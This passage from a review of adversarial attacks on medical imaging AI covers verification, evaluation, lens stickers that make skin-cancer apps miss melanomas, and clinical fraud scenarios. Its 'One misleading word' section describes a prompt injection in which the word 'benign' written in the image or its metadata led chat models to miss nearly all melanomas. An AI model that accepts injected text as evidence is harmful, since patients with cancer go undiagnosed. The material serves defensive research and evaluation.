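Laousy and colleagues left 3D scans for later work. Brain scans would be harder because a perturbation of the same L2 size is spread over many more values. A four-sequence scan with 128 voxels on each side has 8.4 million values, so a perturbation at the certified radius R = 0.67, spread evenly, changes each value by only about 0.06 steps on a 0–255 scale. Certified accuracy would probably fall most for small structures. On chest X-rays at the highest noise level, certified Dice was 0.90 for the lungs but 0.28 for the thin clavicles.

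### Formal verification

Formal verification calculates the range of outputs that a network can produce for an entire set of inputs, instead of testing a sample of them. A verification program follows the set through each layer and, wherever an exact calculation would take too long, replaces the true range with a slightly larger one. VeriVITAL's *Medical Imaging*, a tutorial for one such program, lists three possible results: robust, not robust and unknown. "Unknown" can mean that the calculated range was too wide to show whether the network is robust.

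DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam, in *Verification of Medical Image Classifiers under Clinically Aligned Perturbations*, verified small classifiers for skin lesions and chest X-rays. The images were only 28 by 28 pixels, and the skin networks classified about 70% of clean images correctly. They ran two verification programs on 20 correctly classified images for each combination of network and image change. Across both image types, the programs proved the label stable in about 65% of runs and found a change that altered it in about a quarter.

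They report that shifting the brightness of the whole image caused more failures than letting every pixel vary separately. But they allowed brightness shifts of 5 or 10 steps, while the separate changes had limits of 1 to 5 steps. At equal limits this result would be impossible, since letting pixels vary separately includes shifting them all by the same amount.

Segmentation networks are far larger. In *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025), two leading verifiers ran out of memory on segmentation networks, including those for lung and retinal images. The paper offers a probabilistic guarantee instead.

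Stuart and Duggirala (2025), in *Quantifying Robustness of Medical Image Segmentation Networks Using TensorStars*, verified a 3D U-Net, but for kidneys, and only after shrinking the scans to 32 voxels per side. Even at that size, the network applies its ReLU function about 460,000 times, and the program must solve two optimisation problems to bound each value. In one test, 50 of the 32,768 voxels could vary, each over a range of about one intensity step. The calculation took 35 hours, and with twice the range it didn't finish in a week.

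That test proved that 41 voxels would be misclassified. Stuart and Duggirala describe the change as darkening by up to 0.5%, but in their worked example a voxel with an intensity of 200 ends up between 0 and 1, which is almost black, so the result is less alarming than their description suggests. They estimate that scans of 512 voxels per side would need a method at least a thousand times more efficient.

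The closest work to a verified brain segmentation comes from Vanderbilt University. Johnson, Oguz and colleagues (2024) state in *Generative Neural Network Verification in Medical Imaging Analysis* that they verified networks that outline multiple sclerosis lesions in 3D MRI scans, but their poster reports no scores or perturbation sizes. No published guarantee for skin or brain images comes close to covering a full-size image at a perturbation budget of 4/255.

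### What a credible test requires

Because the certified changes are so small, most claims about defences depend on attacks, and a tester has to show that the attacks worked. Gradient masking leaves signs that are easy to check:

- An attack with more steps should do at least as much damage as one with fewer.
- A larger budget should do at least as much damage as a smaller one. With an unlimited budget, accuracy should reach 0%, since the attacker can replace the image with any other.
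- A white-box attack should do at least as much damage as a transfer or query-only attack, because it has more information.

If a defended network breaks any of these rules, the attack has failed to find adversarial examples that exist. Passing them doesn't prove that the network is robust. The defended MobileNetV2 passed the first rule, with 66.4% accuracy under FGSM and 19.9% under PGD, but its accuracy fell to 0.15% under APGD-CE and Square Attack.

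A tester should use several attacks that fail for different reasons. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) uses all of AutoAttack at budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8/255, and notes that Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so a defence can't stop it by hiding them. Many medical experiments still fall well short of this. In September 2026, for example, Attia and Mukherjee measured adversarial robustness with FGSM alone.

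*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises the advice of *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* as using adaptive and diverse attacks and checking that each attack has converged. An adaptive attack targets the particular defence. For a distilled network, it takes gradients from the logits. For a detector, it has to change the diagnosis without triggering the alarm, and the test should count only images that do both. If the defence uses noise, the attacker should average the gradient over many noisy copies.

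Tests on medical images also need to report the errors that matter to patients. Skin classifier tests should count missed melanomas and harmless lesions flagged, on clean and attacked images, over several training runs. Brain segmentation tests should give the Dice score for each structure or tumour part. Neethunath and colleagues' defended ResNet50 gained 28 percentage points of accuracy under the strongest attack, but it missed about 195 more malignant lesions on unaltered images.

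## Ordinary image faults, camera stickers and tests of apps

Clinical images vary even when nobody attacks them, for example because a doctor tilts the dermatoscope or a patient moves during a scan. Tests of these ordinary faults measure a network's average performance over changes chosen in advance, such as rotations or blur, whereas an attacker searches for the most harmful change within the limit ε. Ordinary faults often alter pixel values by far more than ε, but nobody selects them to fool the network. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018) made this distinction for everyday photographs in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, whose benchmark covers common corruptions but not worst-case ones.

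### Rotations, zooms and repeat photographs

Maron, Schlager and colleagues, in *A benchmark for neural network robustness in skin cancer classification*, published a similar test for melanoma classifiers in 2021. It has three sets of dermoscopic images:

- **SAM** (Skin Archive Munich) contains 319 unmodified images, 194 of melanomas and 125 of moles, all confirmed by biopsy.
- **SAM-C** contains artificially degraded copies, which show how a classifier copes with poor image quality.
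- **SAM-P** contains copies with small changes, which show whether its diagnosis stays the same.

All four convolutional networks in the study were susceptible to both kinds of change. Maron and colleagues withhold the correct labels and score other groups' results themselves, so developers can't tune a network to the test. Melanomas make up 61% of SAM but 11% of HAM10000, so accuracy figures from the two sets aren't comparable.

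A companion study by Maron, Haggenmüller and colleagues, *Robustness of convolutional neural networks in recognition of pigmented skin lesions*, measured how often small changes to an image reverse a diagnosis. Haggenmüller's doctoral thesis, *The Skin Classification Project* (2023), reprints it in full. The researchers trained ResNet50, DenseNet121 and VGG16 five times each to tell melanomas from moles. They made 11 altered copies of a test set, each with one change of orientation, zoom or brightness, and kept the changes small enough that a doctor would still recognise the lesion.

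ResNet50 reversed its diagnosis for 3.5% to 12.2% of images, depending on how they were changed. DenseNet121 did so slightly less often, and VGG16 did so least. The AUROC stayed near 0.9 because it depends only on how the network ranks the images. If a rotation moves one melanoma's score from 0.52 to 0.48 and another's from 0.48 to 0.52, both diagnoses change but the AUROC stays the same. A developer who reports only AUROC would therefore miss these reversals.

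*Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness* found a similar effect in networks that had matched dermatologists on standard tests. Simple changes such as rotation led to wrong diagnoses for 6.5–22% of lesions, depending on the test set.

Maron and colleagues tried three remedies:

1. Additional augmentation, which trains the network on more strongly altered images.
2. Test-time augmentation, which flips and zooms the image to make eight copies and averages the network's answers.
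3. Anti-aliasing, which adds a slight blur wherever the network shrinks its internal maps, so that a shift of one pixel has less effect on which values survive.

Together these reduced reversals on the artificially altered images without lowering the AUROC. They worked better for rotation and zoom than for brightness, and anti-aliasing alone made VGG16 less stable.

The researchers also used a set of images in which doctors had photographed each lesion at least twice. On these images, test-time augmentation always gave a small improvement, but the other remedies helped little or not at all. For some pairs of nearly identical photographs, the networks gave different diagnoses whichever remedy the researchers used. The researchers matched similar-looking photographs by eye, so the exact rates depend partly on their judgement.

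A follow-up by the same group, *Using Multiple Dermoscopic Photographs of One Lesion Improves Melanoma Classification* (2023), compared classifying a lesion from a single photograph with classifying it from several real ones. With three photographs per lesion, the largest change in the classifier's confidence averaged 0.149 when it classified one view at a time and 0.115 when it combined real views. Combining artificial variants of one photograph brought no improvement. This casts some doubt on the earlier gain from test-time augmentation and suggests that computer-made rotations and zooms are a poor substitute for the variation between real photographs.

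### Noise, motion and a change of scanner

Motion artifacts are common in MRI, affecting up to 42% of clinical scans according to a figure cited in *Interpretable Motion Artificat Detection in structural Brain MRI* (2026).

Mielcarz, Klaaby and Mehdipour Ghazi (2026), in *Do 3D Medical Foundation Models See Through MRI Artifacts?*, simulated seven faults in BraTS-Africa scans, which include four MRI sequences per patient. They studied five pretrained encoders, which turn a scan into a list of numbers for other programs to use. They also studied a separate network that segments tumours.

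One of the faults was scanner noise. With intensities I between 0 and 1, they computed each noisy voxel as

√((I + σe₁)² + (σe₂)²),

where e₁ and e₂ are random numbers with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The result can't be negative, so noise turns black background grey. The noise level σ ran from 0.07 to 0.15, or 18 to 38 steps out of 255. Even the lowest level is more than twice the 8/255 limit in many attacks on 3D scans, and individual voxels often change by much more than σ.

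Another fault was ghosting, in which faint, displaced copies of the head appear in the image. A scanner records the image as a set of waves of different frequencies, and ghosts appear when some of these recordings don't match the rest. To imitate this, Mielcarz and colleagues weakened every third line of the frequency data to 45–70% of its original strength. They note that this doesn't fully simulate a patient moving during the scan.

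Ghosting and noise disturbed the tumour segmentation most. The researchers measured consistency rather than accuracy, so a network that misses the same tumour in the clean and the faulty scan counts as perfectly consistent. They also chose the fault strengths by eye, which means the results can't be used to estimate how often a hospital would see segmentation errors of this size.

3DINO, trained on about 100,000 scans of many organs, was the steadiest encoder overall. NeuroVFM, trained on 5.24 million volumes of brain and head imaging, was only intermediate, so a larger or more specialised training set doesn't guarantee steadiness. Because the encoders also differ in design and training method, the comparison doesn't show that varied training data caused the difference. An encoder's steadiness only partly matched the effect on segmentation, so a hospital would need to test the complete system.

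*Rewiring Development in Brain Segmentation* (2025) tested more realistic motion by applying random shifts and rotations of increasing size to 120 test volumes, using a method that imitates movement during the scan. The researchers report that LODi, their own network for infant brains, held up well as the motion became more severe.

Resistance to one fault may not extend to another. In *Assessing and Enhancing the Robustness of Brain Tumor Segmentation*, Alwadee, Sun and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise or blur to BraTS 2020 scans. Dice scores stayed almost level up to a certain strength of either fault, then fell. They then added a probabilistic bottleneck, which makes the middle of the network use random samples instead of fixed values. With it, Dice scores stayed almost level up to considerably stronger noise, but it helped much less against blur.

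*Benchmarking the Reproducibility of Brain MRI Segmentation Across Scanners and Time* (Kondrateva, Barg and Vasiliev, 2025) tested FastSurfer, a widely used whole-brain segmentation network, on 15 real scans of one healthy adult, with no simulation. The first five scans came from one scanner on consecutive days, and the other ten came from other sites.

| Structure | Same scanner | Other scanners |
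|---|---|---|
| Left hippocampus | 4.42–4.44 cm³ | 4.16–4.53 cm³ |
| Right amygdala | 1.73–1.75 cm³ | 1.50–1.85 cm³ |

Kondrateva and colleagues estimate the noise from changing scanners at up to 10%, but the smallest amygdala volume was 13% below the smallest from the original scanner. They question whether doctors can track a real 5–10% change in such small structures if the patient's scans come from different machines.

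Changing the software also changes the measured volume. In 73 scans of another healthy man, taken over 17 years, the average volume of the left hippocampus differed by about 12% between FastSurfer and a second network, SynthSeg. The paper is inconsistent about which network gave the larger volumes.

These errors are serious for a doctor monitoring dementia, but they are small compared with those from a white-box attack. A different scanner changes almost every voxel, often by more than an attack would, yet FastSurfer still found the hippocampus and measured it to within several per cent. PGD with a limit of 8/255 reduced the Dice scores of Malik and colleagues' heart-segmentation networks to 0.25 or less.

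### Whether tolerance of ordinary faults predicts resistance to attacks

Robustness to small adversarial changes does not guarantee robustness to ordinary image faults, or the reverse. A network that withstood every change within ε would also withstand noise within ε, but a small rotation moves edges and can change pixels by much more than ε. A network can also tolerate thousands of random changes and still fail on the one that an attacker computes.

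Evidence is mixed on whether skin and brain networks that handle ordinary image changes well also resist attacks. In the 2018 comparison, the networks ranked in much the same order under the noise controls as under the attacks, but U-Net's losses were far smaller under noise. Attia and Mukherjee's classifier trained on varied skin backgrounds was steadier when the background changed and did somewhat better under FGSM, though it still failed on four out of five images under that attack. VGG16, the steadiest network in the companion study, was also the least affected of seven designs by Hirano and colleagues' untargeted universal patterns, but they still changed 88% of its labels, compared with 92% for ResNet50.

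Oda and Takemoto's 2025 study of transparent stickers for camera lenses, *Mobile applications for skin cancer detection are vulnerable*, provides the largest set of matched figures. Before printing any stickers, the researchers simulated them on 11 networks trained on HAM10000. Each sticker had 25 soft-edged coloured dots with an opacity of 0.2. A program adjusted the dots' positions and colours to raise one network's loss across many images, and the researchers then tested the finished pattern on the other ten networks. The control patterns used dots with random positions and colours.

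The table gives the share of test images that each network misclassified. The last column is an average over the ten patterns made on other networks, calculated from the published results.

| Network | No dots | Random dots | Optimised dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 13.2% | 23.6% | 73.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 12.2% | 18.2% | 71.6% |
| VGG-16 | 13.9% | 15.9% | 66.7% |
| VGG-19 | 14.2% | 16.6% | 68.0% |
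| MobileNetV2 | 16.0% | 21.6% | 70.3% |
| MobileNetV3 | 14.1% | 20.4% | 62.7% |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 14.4% | 25.4% | 71.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 12.4% | 16.2% | 68.6% |
| DenseNet-201 | 12.0% | 19.0% | 76.2% |
| ViT-Small-16 | 10.4% | 18.8% | 33.3% |
| ViT-Base-16 | 9.8% | 15.3% | 70.4% |

Random dots raised error rates by between 2 and 11 percentage points, although Oda and Takemoto conclude that they hardly caused any errors. VGG-16 lost the least accuracy to random dots but misclassified two thirds of the images with optimised dots. ViT-Small-16, a small vision transformer, lost more accuracy to random dots than most networks but was by far the most resistant to optimised dots.

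Across all 11 networks, the correlation between the errors added by random dots and the error rate with optimised dots is about −0.1, so one barely predicts the other. Without ViT-Small-16 the correlation is about 0.5, but with so few networks neither value is reliable. A developer should therefore run both kinds of test. Passing the test for ordinary faults is useful because a clinic will meet those faults every day, but it isn't evidence of security.

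### Skin-cancer apps on unaltered images

The more errors an app makes on ordinary photographs, the fewer an attacker can add. Suppose a test uses 200 photographs, 20 of them melanomas, and an app calls every lesion harmless. The app is right on 90% of the photographs, but it already misses every melanoma, so an attack can't make it miss more. A test with only 20 melanomas also can't rank good apps precisely. Even if an app found all 20, the 95% confidence interval for its long-run miss rate would extend to about 17%.

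The accuracy figures that developers report aren't a reliable guide. In September 2024, Oda and Takemoto chose three apps whose descriptions mentioned neural networks, and first tested them without stickers. DermoApp, with a reported accuracy of 96.8%, was right on 75.3% of 150 images. SkiniveMD, which its developer presents as a tool for health professionals with an accuracy of about 90%, was right on 57.5% of 40 images. Blemish Types was right on 85.0% of 40 images, which is higher than its advertised accuracy of 70.5%. The researchers pointed the device's camera at images on a monitor, which may have lowered the apps' accuracy.

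Some software is better at diagnosing skin cancer than the weak apps. ReachMD's *Limits of AI for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Real-World Settings* (2026) summarises a study on images meant to reflect everyday practice. A recent foundation model beat doctors in their first three years of practice and performed about as well as those who had practised for three to ten, but dermatologists with over a decade of experience did better than every model.

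### Stickers on the camera lens

For the physical attack, Oda and Takemoto printed the dot patterns on transparent film with an ordinary inkjet printer and stuck the film over the lens. They had no access to the apps' networks, so this was a transfer attack. They fixed the device about 15 cm from the monitor, under steady indoor light.

One dot on a sticker, at an opacity of 0.2, can shift a colour value by up to about 51 steps out of 255, compared with 4 or 8 in a typical pixel attack. People still easily overlook the change because it is a smooth tint. However, the attacker can't set each pixel separately, and one sticker has to work on every lesion. In the simulation, VGG-16 classified 4.5% of melanomas and 13.9% of moles correctly under the pattern made on ResNet-18. It called most of the images vascular lesions, which are usually benign.

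The next table shows the share of images that each app misclassified. The researchers made 11 stickers, one from each network. The "with sticker" columns give results for the ResNet-18 sticker, and the last column covers all 11.

| App | Melanomas, no sticker | Melanomas, with sticker | Moles, no sticker | Moles, with sticker | Melanomas, all stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DermoApp | 33% | 83% | 8% | 6% | 70–86% |
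| SkiniveMD | 60% | 85% | 25% | 25% | 60–85% |
| Blemish Types | 15% | 60% | 15% | 10% | 50–70% |

The abstract gives success rates of 50–80% for melanomas, but these include melanomas that the apps misclassified without a sticker. The ResNet-18 sticker raised the misclassification rate by 50 percentage points for DermoApp, 45 for Blemish Types and 25 for SkiniveMD. Blemish Types and SkiniveMD were each tested on only 20 melanomas, so SkiniveMD's increase amounts to five images. Of the melanomas that the apps classified correctly without the sticker, the sticker changed the result for 51 of 67 with DermoApp, 9 of 17 with Blemish Types and 7 of 8 with SkiniveMD.

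Almost all the errors were of the dangerous kind, in which an app misses a melanoma. DermoApp answers only "melanoma" or "not melanoma", so each of its errors on a melanoma is a missed cancer. The same sticker didn't increase any app's errors on moles.

It isn't clear how much of this comes from the optimised pattern. In the simulation, patterns made on MobileNetV3 caused error rates of 29–50% on other networks, while those made on ResNet-18 caused 79–92% on every network but one. The difference was much smaller on the apps, which misclassified 73%, 70% and 60% of melanomas with the MobileNetV3 sticker and 83%, 85% and 60% with the ResNet-18 sticker. The pattern may therefore matter little, and any tinted film over the lens might make these apps miss melanomas.

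Tests with a blank film and a film with random dots would show whether the specific dot pattern caused the harm, but Oda and Takemoto report no such control on the apps. They tested random dots only in the simulation, which doesn't include the haze of a real film or the effects of photographing a screen. If a blank film did similar harm, the result would be closer to an ordinary image fault than to an attack, and a scratched or greasy lens might do the same.

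The scoring rule also raised the error rates. For DermoApp and Blemish Types, the researchers photographed an image up to three times and counted it as misclassified if any attempt gave a wrong answer. An app that errs independently on 30% of attempts would have an error rate of 66% over three. The same rule seems to apply to the results without stickers, so it can't explain the whole increase. But it would exaggerate the effect of a sticker that only made an app's answers less stable.

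### One misleading word

In the experiment from *AI in Dermato-Oncology*, one misleading word cut the accuracy of general-purpose chat models from about 60% to under 2%. The researchers tested the public web versions of Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 in April 2026, submitting each image three times under each condition.

The researchers added a word that contradicted the diagnosis to every image, "malign" for moles and "benign" for melanomas. They wrote it in small letters in a corner of the image, put it in the file's metadata, or did both. All three methods worked about equally well.

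This attack differs more from pixel perturbation than a sticker does. The attacker doesn't compute gradients or optimise anything, and the version in the metadata leaves every pixel unchanged, so its ε is zero. The attack works because the model uses text that arrives with the image as evidence about the lesion, a weakness known as prompt injection. Text in the metadata can't affect a classifier that receives only pixels, but adversarial training on altered pixels would not stop a model that receives the metadata from relying on it.

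The researchers call their result an upper bound because the attacker has to know the true diagnosis to choose the opposite word. That is right for overall accuracy, but an attacker who only wants to hide cancers could write "benign" on every image without knowing any diagnosis. The melanomas would then carry the same word as in the experiment, where the models missed nearly all of them. Overall accuracy would probably stay near 50%, because half the images are moles, which the models would correctly call benign.

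The experiment didn't test correct or irrelevant words, so it can't show how far the models would also follow helpful text. This matters because images often carry text by accident. The researchers mention screenshots from teaching files, labels added when a hospital exports an image, and descriptive file names. A model that repeats a correct label from a file name would look more accurate in a test than it is.

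Repeating the question doesn't expose the manipulation. Across the three attempts, each model contradicted itself on 15–25% of lesions when the images were clean, but on at most 2% when the misleading word was present. A user who treated consistent answers as reliable would therefore trust the wrong answers most.

The models were poor at the task to begin with. Claude found 61.5% of the melanomas and correctly called 65.4% of the moles benign, while GPT-5.4 found 38.5% and correctly called 76.9% benign. Many of the moles were atypical, which made the test harder than everyday practice, and the set didn't include the two darkest skin types. The researchers suggest stripping metadata and checking images for added text before giving them to the model, but they didn't test either measure.

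## What the failures mean for clinical deployment

Most attack experiments assume that the attacker already has access to the image. In a clinic, the image passes through several devices and programs before anyone acts on the result, and different people can reach it at each point. An attack that works perfectly in a laboratory may need access that hardly anyone has, and a cruder attack may be more practical if it needs only brief access to the camera.

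### From the skin to the diagnosis

A typical skin-lesion tool works with a phone or a camera attached to a dermatoscope. The device sends the photograph to a server, where a program shrinks it and passes it to the network. The network returns a diagnosis or a risk score, and someone enters it in the patient's record.

| Where the image is | Who could alter it | Access needed | Closest experiments |
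|---|---|---|---|
| In front of the camera | Patients, clinic staff | The skin or the lens, but no files | Oda and Takemoto's lens stickers |
| On the clinic's phone or computer | The doctor, other staff, malware | The image file | Transfer attacks, universal patterns, query-only attacks |
| On its way to the server | An intruder on the clinic's network | Unprotected network traffic | The same |
| Inside the program, after shrinking | The developer's staff, an intruder on the server | The running software, and probably the network's parameters | FGSM, PGD and other white-box attacks |
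| In the patient's record | Anyone who can edit the record | The record system | None, because the attacker doesn't need to fool the network |

The experiments that cut accuracy to 0% belong in the fourth row. They assume that the attacker has the network's parameters and can change the image just before the network receives it. A doctor who uploads photographs cannot change the image at that point, and has the parameters only if the developer has published the network.

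Shrinking the image also makes the attack harder. A 12-megapixel photograph has about 240 pixels for each pixel of a 224 by 224 image, and most researchers alter the small version directly. An attacker who changes the original file needs a change that survives the shrinking and any JPEG compression. An attacker who knows how the program shrinks images can find one by including that step when computing the gradient.

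### From the scanner to the outline

A brain scan goes through more steps. The scanner's computer turns the raw signal into images and sends them to the hospital's image archive. Another program collects the required sequences, aligns them, removes the skull from the images and rescales the intensities. The network then labels the voxels, and the result goes to a radiologist or radiotherapy planner, or into a report that lists volumes.

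An attacker inside the scanner's own software could carry out the reconstruction attacks that made false grooves appear in the brain's surface. An intruder who reaches the archive could alter all four sequences of a tumour patient at once, which did far more damage in Cheng and Ji's experiment than altering one. Access to the hospital's network may be enough to alter scans that travel unprotected. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, recommends in *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) that manufacturers assume an attacker controls the hospital network and can alter the data on it.

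Most experiments on brain tumours don't quite match this attacker, because they use BraTS scans, which the organisers have already aligned and stripped of the skull. A change made in the archive would have to survive those steps. Aligning a scan averages neighbouring voxels, which tends to remove fine-grained changes, so broad brightness changes like VAFA's would probably survive better. Nobody seems to have tested this on brain scans.

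Brain-scan file formats, however, help an attacker. Scanners commonly store 12 bits per voxel, which gives 4,096 levels of grey, while a photograph has 256 levels per colour. A perturbation budget of 8/255 of the intensity range therefore allows a change of about 128 levels in a scan, and much smaller changes also survive when the file is saved.

### Who would gain

Finlayson and colleagues argue that the people with the best reasons to attack a medical neural network already work in healthcare. The United States spent about $3.3 trillion on healthcare in 2016, and one estimate put the cost of medical fraud in 2011 as high as $272 billion. Much of what a doctor or hospital earns depends on the diagnosis codes in the record, so some choose the codes that pay most. Insurers respond by demanding proof of the diagnosis. Finlayson and colleagues expected insurers to start asking for confirmation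 from software, which would let anyone able to manipulate the software's output influence the payment.

A dermatologist in Florida received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. An insurer could try to prevent such fraud by having a network check every dermoscopic image before paying for surgery. But a dishonest dermatologist could add adversarial noise to images of harmless lesions so that the network classified them as malignant. If the dermatologist chose borderline lesions, even an expert who reviewed the images would struggle to prove the diagnosis wrong.

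Insurers have the opposite motive. In another scenario, official rules require an insurer to pay for eye surgery whenever a network confirms the disease, so the insurer alters mildly positive images to make them negative. The same attack on skin-lesion images would cause missed melanomas instead of unnecessary operations.

Drug companies could gain the most from a single result. Finlayson and colleagues cite a median revenue of $1.67 billion for a cancer drug within about four years of approval. Regulators sometimes accept a change in tumour size on a scan as evidence that a drug works. If a network measured the tumours, a company could alter the scans so that the tumours seemed to shrink. The paper's example is chest imaging, but a company testing a brain tumour drug would have the same motive.

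Substituting another patient's image would be easier than adding adversarial noise, but easier to catch. Finlayson and colleagues point out that X-rays, retinal images and skin photographs can be nearly as distinctive as fingerprints. An insurer could compare each new image with the patient's earlier ones and search for the same image in other claims. Adversarial noise leaves those identifying features in place.

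They also think medicine is a relatively easy target. Doctors take images in standard positions and lighting, so an attack doesn't have to work from every angle as it would against a self-driving car. Developers tend to start from the same few pretrained networks, so an attack built against one system is more likely to work on another. Hospitals are also slow to replace software. In 2013 most US hospitals still used a list of disease codes published in 1978, although its replacement had come out in 1990.

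To defraud an insurer, a dermatologist would need the insurer's network to give a particular wrong answer. In Finlayson and colleagues' test, noise made on a separately trained network of the same design still misled the target, but Hirano and colleagues' patterns for producing a melanoma diagnosis had almost no effect on other designs. The fraud would therefore depend heavily on guessing the design of the insurer's network. If every test image had to be a real insurance claim, the dermatologist also couldn't experiment much.

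There is little evidence on whether the drug company could succeed. It would need to shrink a tumour's outline by a believable amount without changing the rest of the segmentation. Researchers have mostly tried to lower the Dice score as far as possible instead. The closest attempt was the 2018 attack that aimed to enlarge one brain structure, but it disrupted much of the segmentation when transferred to other networks.

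### Easier ways to cheat

Someone who can rewrite an image file can often rewrite the diagnosis too. A hospital employee who wanted to harm a patient could change a word in the report without needing gradients or a substitute network. A criminal gang that breaks into a hospital can make more money by locking the files and demanding a ransom than by altering images. Most of the past incidents the FDA cites are ransomware attacks, including WannaCry and a 2020 attack that forced a German hospital to divert patients.

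This objection is strong when the attacker controls both the image and the record. It is weaker in the billing and drug-trial scenarios, where the attacker supplies the image but someone else runs the network and keeps the result. The dermatologist can write "melanoma" in the clinic's notes but can't edit the output of the insurer's software. The objection also doesn't apply to someone who tampers with the lens and has no access to any computer.

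Even these attackers have simpler options. A dermatologist could photograph a different lesion on the same patient, which an identity check might not catch, or keep rephotographing the original lesion until the software gave the desired answer. Small rotations and zooms reversed some diagnoses in Maron and colleagues' tests, and reversals should be more common among the borderline lesions that a cheat would choose. An insurer worried about fraud should probably deal with repeat photographs before PGD.

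Finlayson and colleagues describe only hypothetical scenarios and name no case of anyone using adversarial noise on a patient's image. The Florida dermatologist committed ordinary fraud. Laboratory experiments can't show how common such attacks are, and a successful one might leave no trace, so a lack of reports would be weak evidence that they don't happen. But without evidence of attacks, it is hard to justify a defence that lowers accuracy on genuine images.

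The FDA holds that nobody can calculate the likelihood of a security incident from past data or modelling, so manufacturers should instead assess how easily someone could exploit a weakness and how much harm would follow. By that standard, a lens sticker deserves attention even if nobody has used one outside a laboratory, because an attacker needs only an inkjet printer and brief access to the camera.

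### Stress tests without an attacker

A developer might still run attacks on a network that nobody is likely to attack, as a stress test, which was the main purpose of Paschali and colleagues' 2018 comparison. An adversarial example proves that an image very close to a real one can produce a wrong answer. It can also show that the network relies on patterns a doctor would ignore, which is useful to know before using it on images from a new camera or scanner.

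However, a successful attack shows that some image can make the network fail. It does not show that a clinic will ever see such an image, because ordinary noise will almost never produce the harmful changes.

A better stress test for a clinic without an attacker is to search for the worst case among changes that really occur. The tester would try many rotations, zooms, brightness levels and amounts of blur on each skin image, or realistic noise and motion on each scan, and count the image as a failure if any of them produced a wrong answer. The resulting failure rate can be much higher than the average across changes. If each of 11 ordinary changes reversed 5% of diagnoses, and the reversals were independent, 43% of images would have at least one reversal. In practice the same borderline images tend to fail repeatedly, so the share would be lower, but it can't be calculated from the average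 alone.

This is also closer to what regulators have in mind. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA asks developers, where the risk justifies it, to assess robustness to "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data and conditions of use".

### From wrong outputs to harm

False alarms and missed melanomas from a skin-lesion tool have very different consequences. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary biopsy, with a scar and an anxious wait, but a pathologist examines the tissue and corrects the mistake. A patient whose melanoma is missed may go home without further tests, and the cancer can spread until someone looks at the lesion again.

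An attack can raise a network's accuracy while making it more dangerous. Suppose a clinic examines 1,000 lesions, 20 of them melanomas, and its network correctly classifies 17 of the melanomas and 80% of the harmless lesions, for an overall accuracy of about 80%. An attack that made the network call every lesion harmless would raise accuracy to 98%, but the network would miss all 20 melanomas.

A clinic would probably also notice a wave of false alarms sooner than a wave of missed melanomas, because its pathologists would report one harmless biopsy after another. Patients with missed melanomas come back months or years later, perhaps to a different clinic. The FDA's draft raises a similar concern that users may be less likely to notice a decline in a device's performance if the process is highly automated, or if the professionals who use the device aren't the ones who see the patient afterwards.

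A radiologist who sees a badly scrambled segmentation of a brain scan can outline the tumour by hand, so the harm is mainly lost time. A slightly wrong outline is more dangerous because it looks reasonable. If a round tumour 30 mm across (about 14 cm³) grows by 20% in volume, its diameter increases by less than 2 mm, so its edge moves by about 1 mm, the width of one voxel in many scans. A network that missed this growth and drew the old outline would have a Dice score of 0.91. That would count as a failed attack in most attack studies, but the error might lead a doctor to continue a treatment that had stopped working.

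Radiotherapy planners use tumor outlines to decide where to aim the beam. An outline that misses a small separate growth can leave it untreated, while one that extends too far exposes healthy brain to radiation.

Trends in brain volume are even harder to check by eye. Suppose a hippocampus, a structure that shrinks in Alzheimer's disease, has a volume of about 4.4 cm³ and loses 3% of it, or 0.13 cm³, in a year. If an attack or a fault enlarged the second measurement by 3%, the report would show almost no change, and nobody could see the error in the scan. Even without an attack, changing the scanner shifted measured hippocampal volumes by more than 3% in Kondrateva and colleagues' tests.

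Whether an error reaches the patient depends on how much the doctor relies on the tool. The attack experiments on skin and brain images test the network alone. The FDA regards reader studies, which compare doctors with and without the software, as the usual main test for tools that help doctors read images. A reader study that included altered images would show how often doctors accept a wrong answer, and whether those who look at the lesion first are harder to mislead than those who see the network's answer first.

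### What the FDA asks for

The FDA issued its current cybersecurity guidance on 3 February 2026, but most of the content isn't new. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, the agency used its "Level 2" procedure for minor revisions, and the changes include aligning the text with a new quality-system rule. The guidance's recommendations are not binding, but the law requires a company that applies to sell a "cyber device" to submit a plan for dealing with weaknesses found later, list the software components, and maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security. The FDA reads the term "cyber device" broadly, and even a USB port can be enough for a product to qualify.

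The guidance mentions AI only in passing. Its recommended tests include "robustness" and fuzz testing, in which the tester feeds the device malformed or unexpected data to see whether it fails. Such a test would normally miss an adversarial image, because the image is a valid file with ordinary dimensions and every pixel in the normal range. The program processes the file correctly, but the network still gives the wrong diagnosis.

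The FDA also considers a change to an algorithm generally unlikely to affect cybersecurity if the software's structure and connections stay the same. That may be reasonable for a conventional program, but retraining a neural network on different data can change how easily it is fooled, as happened with Attia and Mukherjee's skin classifiers. A manufacturer should therefore repeat its attack tests after retraining, even if no connection or security feature has changed.

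In its January 2025 draft on AI-enabled devices, the FDA describes "model evasion", in which attackers craft or modify inputs so that a model classifies them wrongly. The FDA suggests adversarial training and strict checks that the input fits the expected pattern. It also warns that adversarial training can reduce accuracy and asks companies to explain how they manage the trade-off. That request is sensible, given how many malignant lesions some of Neethunath and colleagues' defended networks missed. The minimum tests in the draft are fuzz testing and penetration testing, where specialists try to break into the system, but neither has to include a gradient-based attack on the network.

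The draft is not final and is not yet for implementation (Federal Register, 2025). The FDA placed the final version on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026 but had not finished it by October 2026. That month, the agency made it a top priority for the following 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

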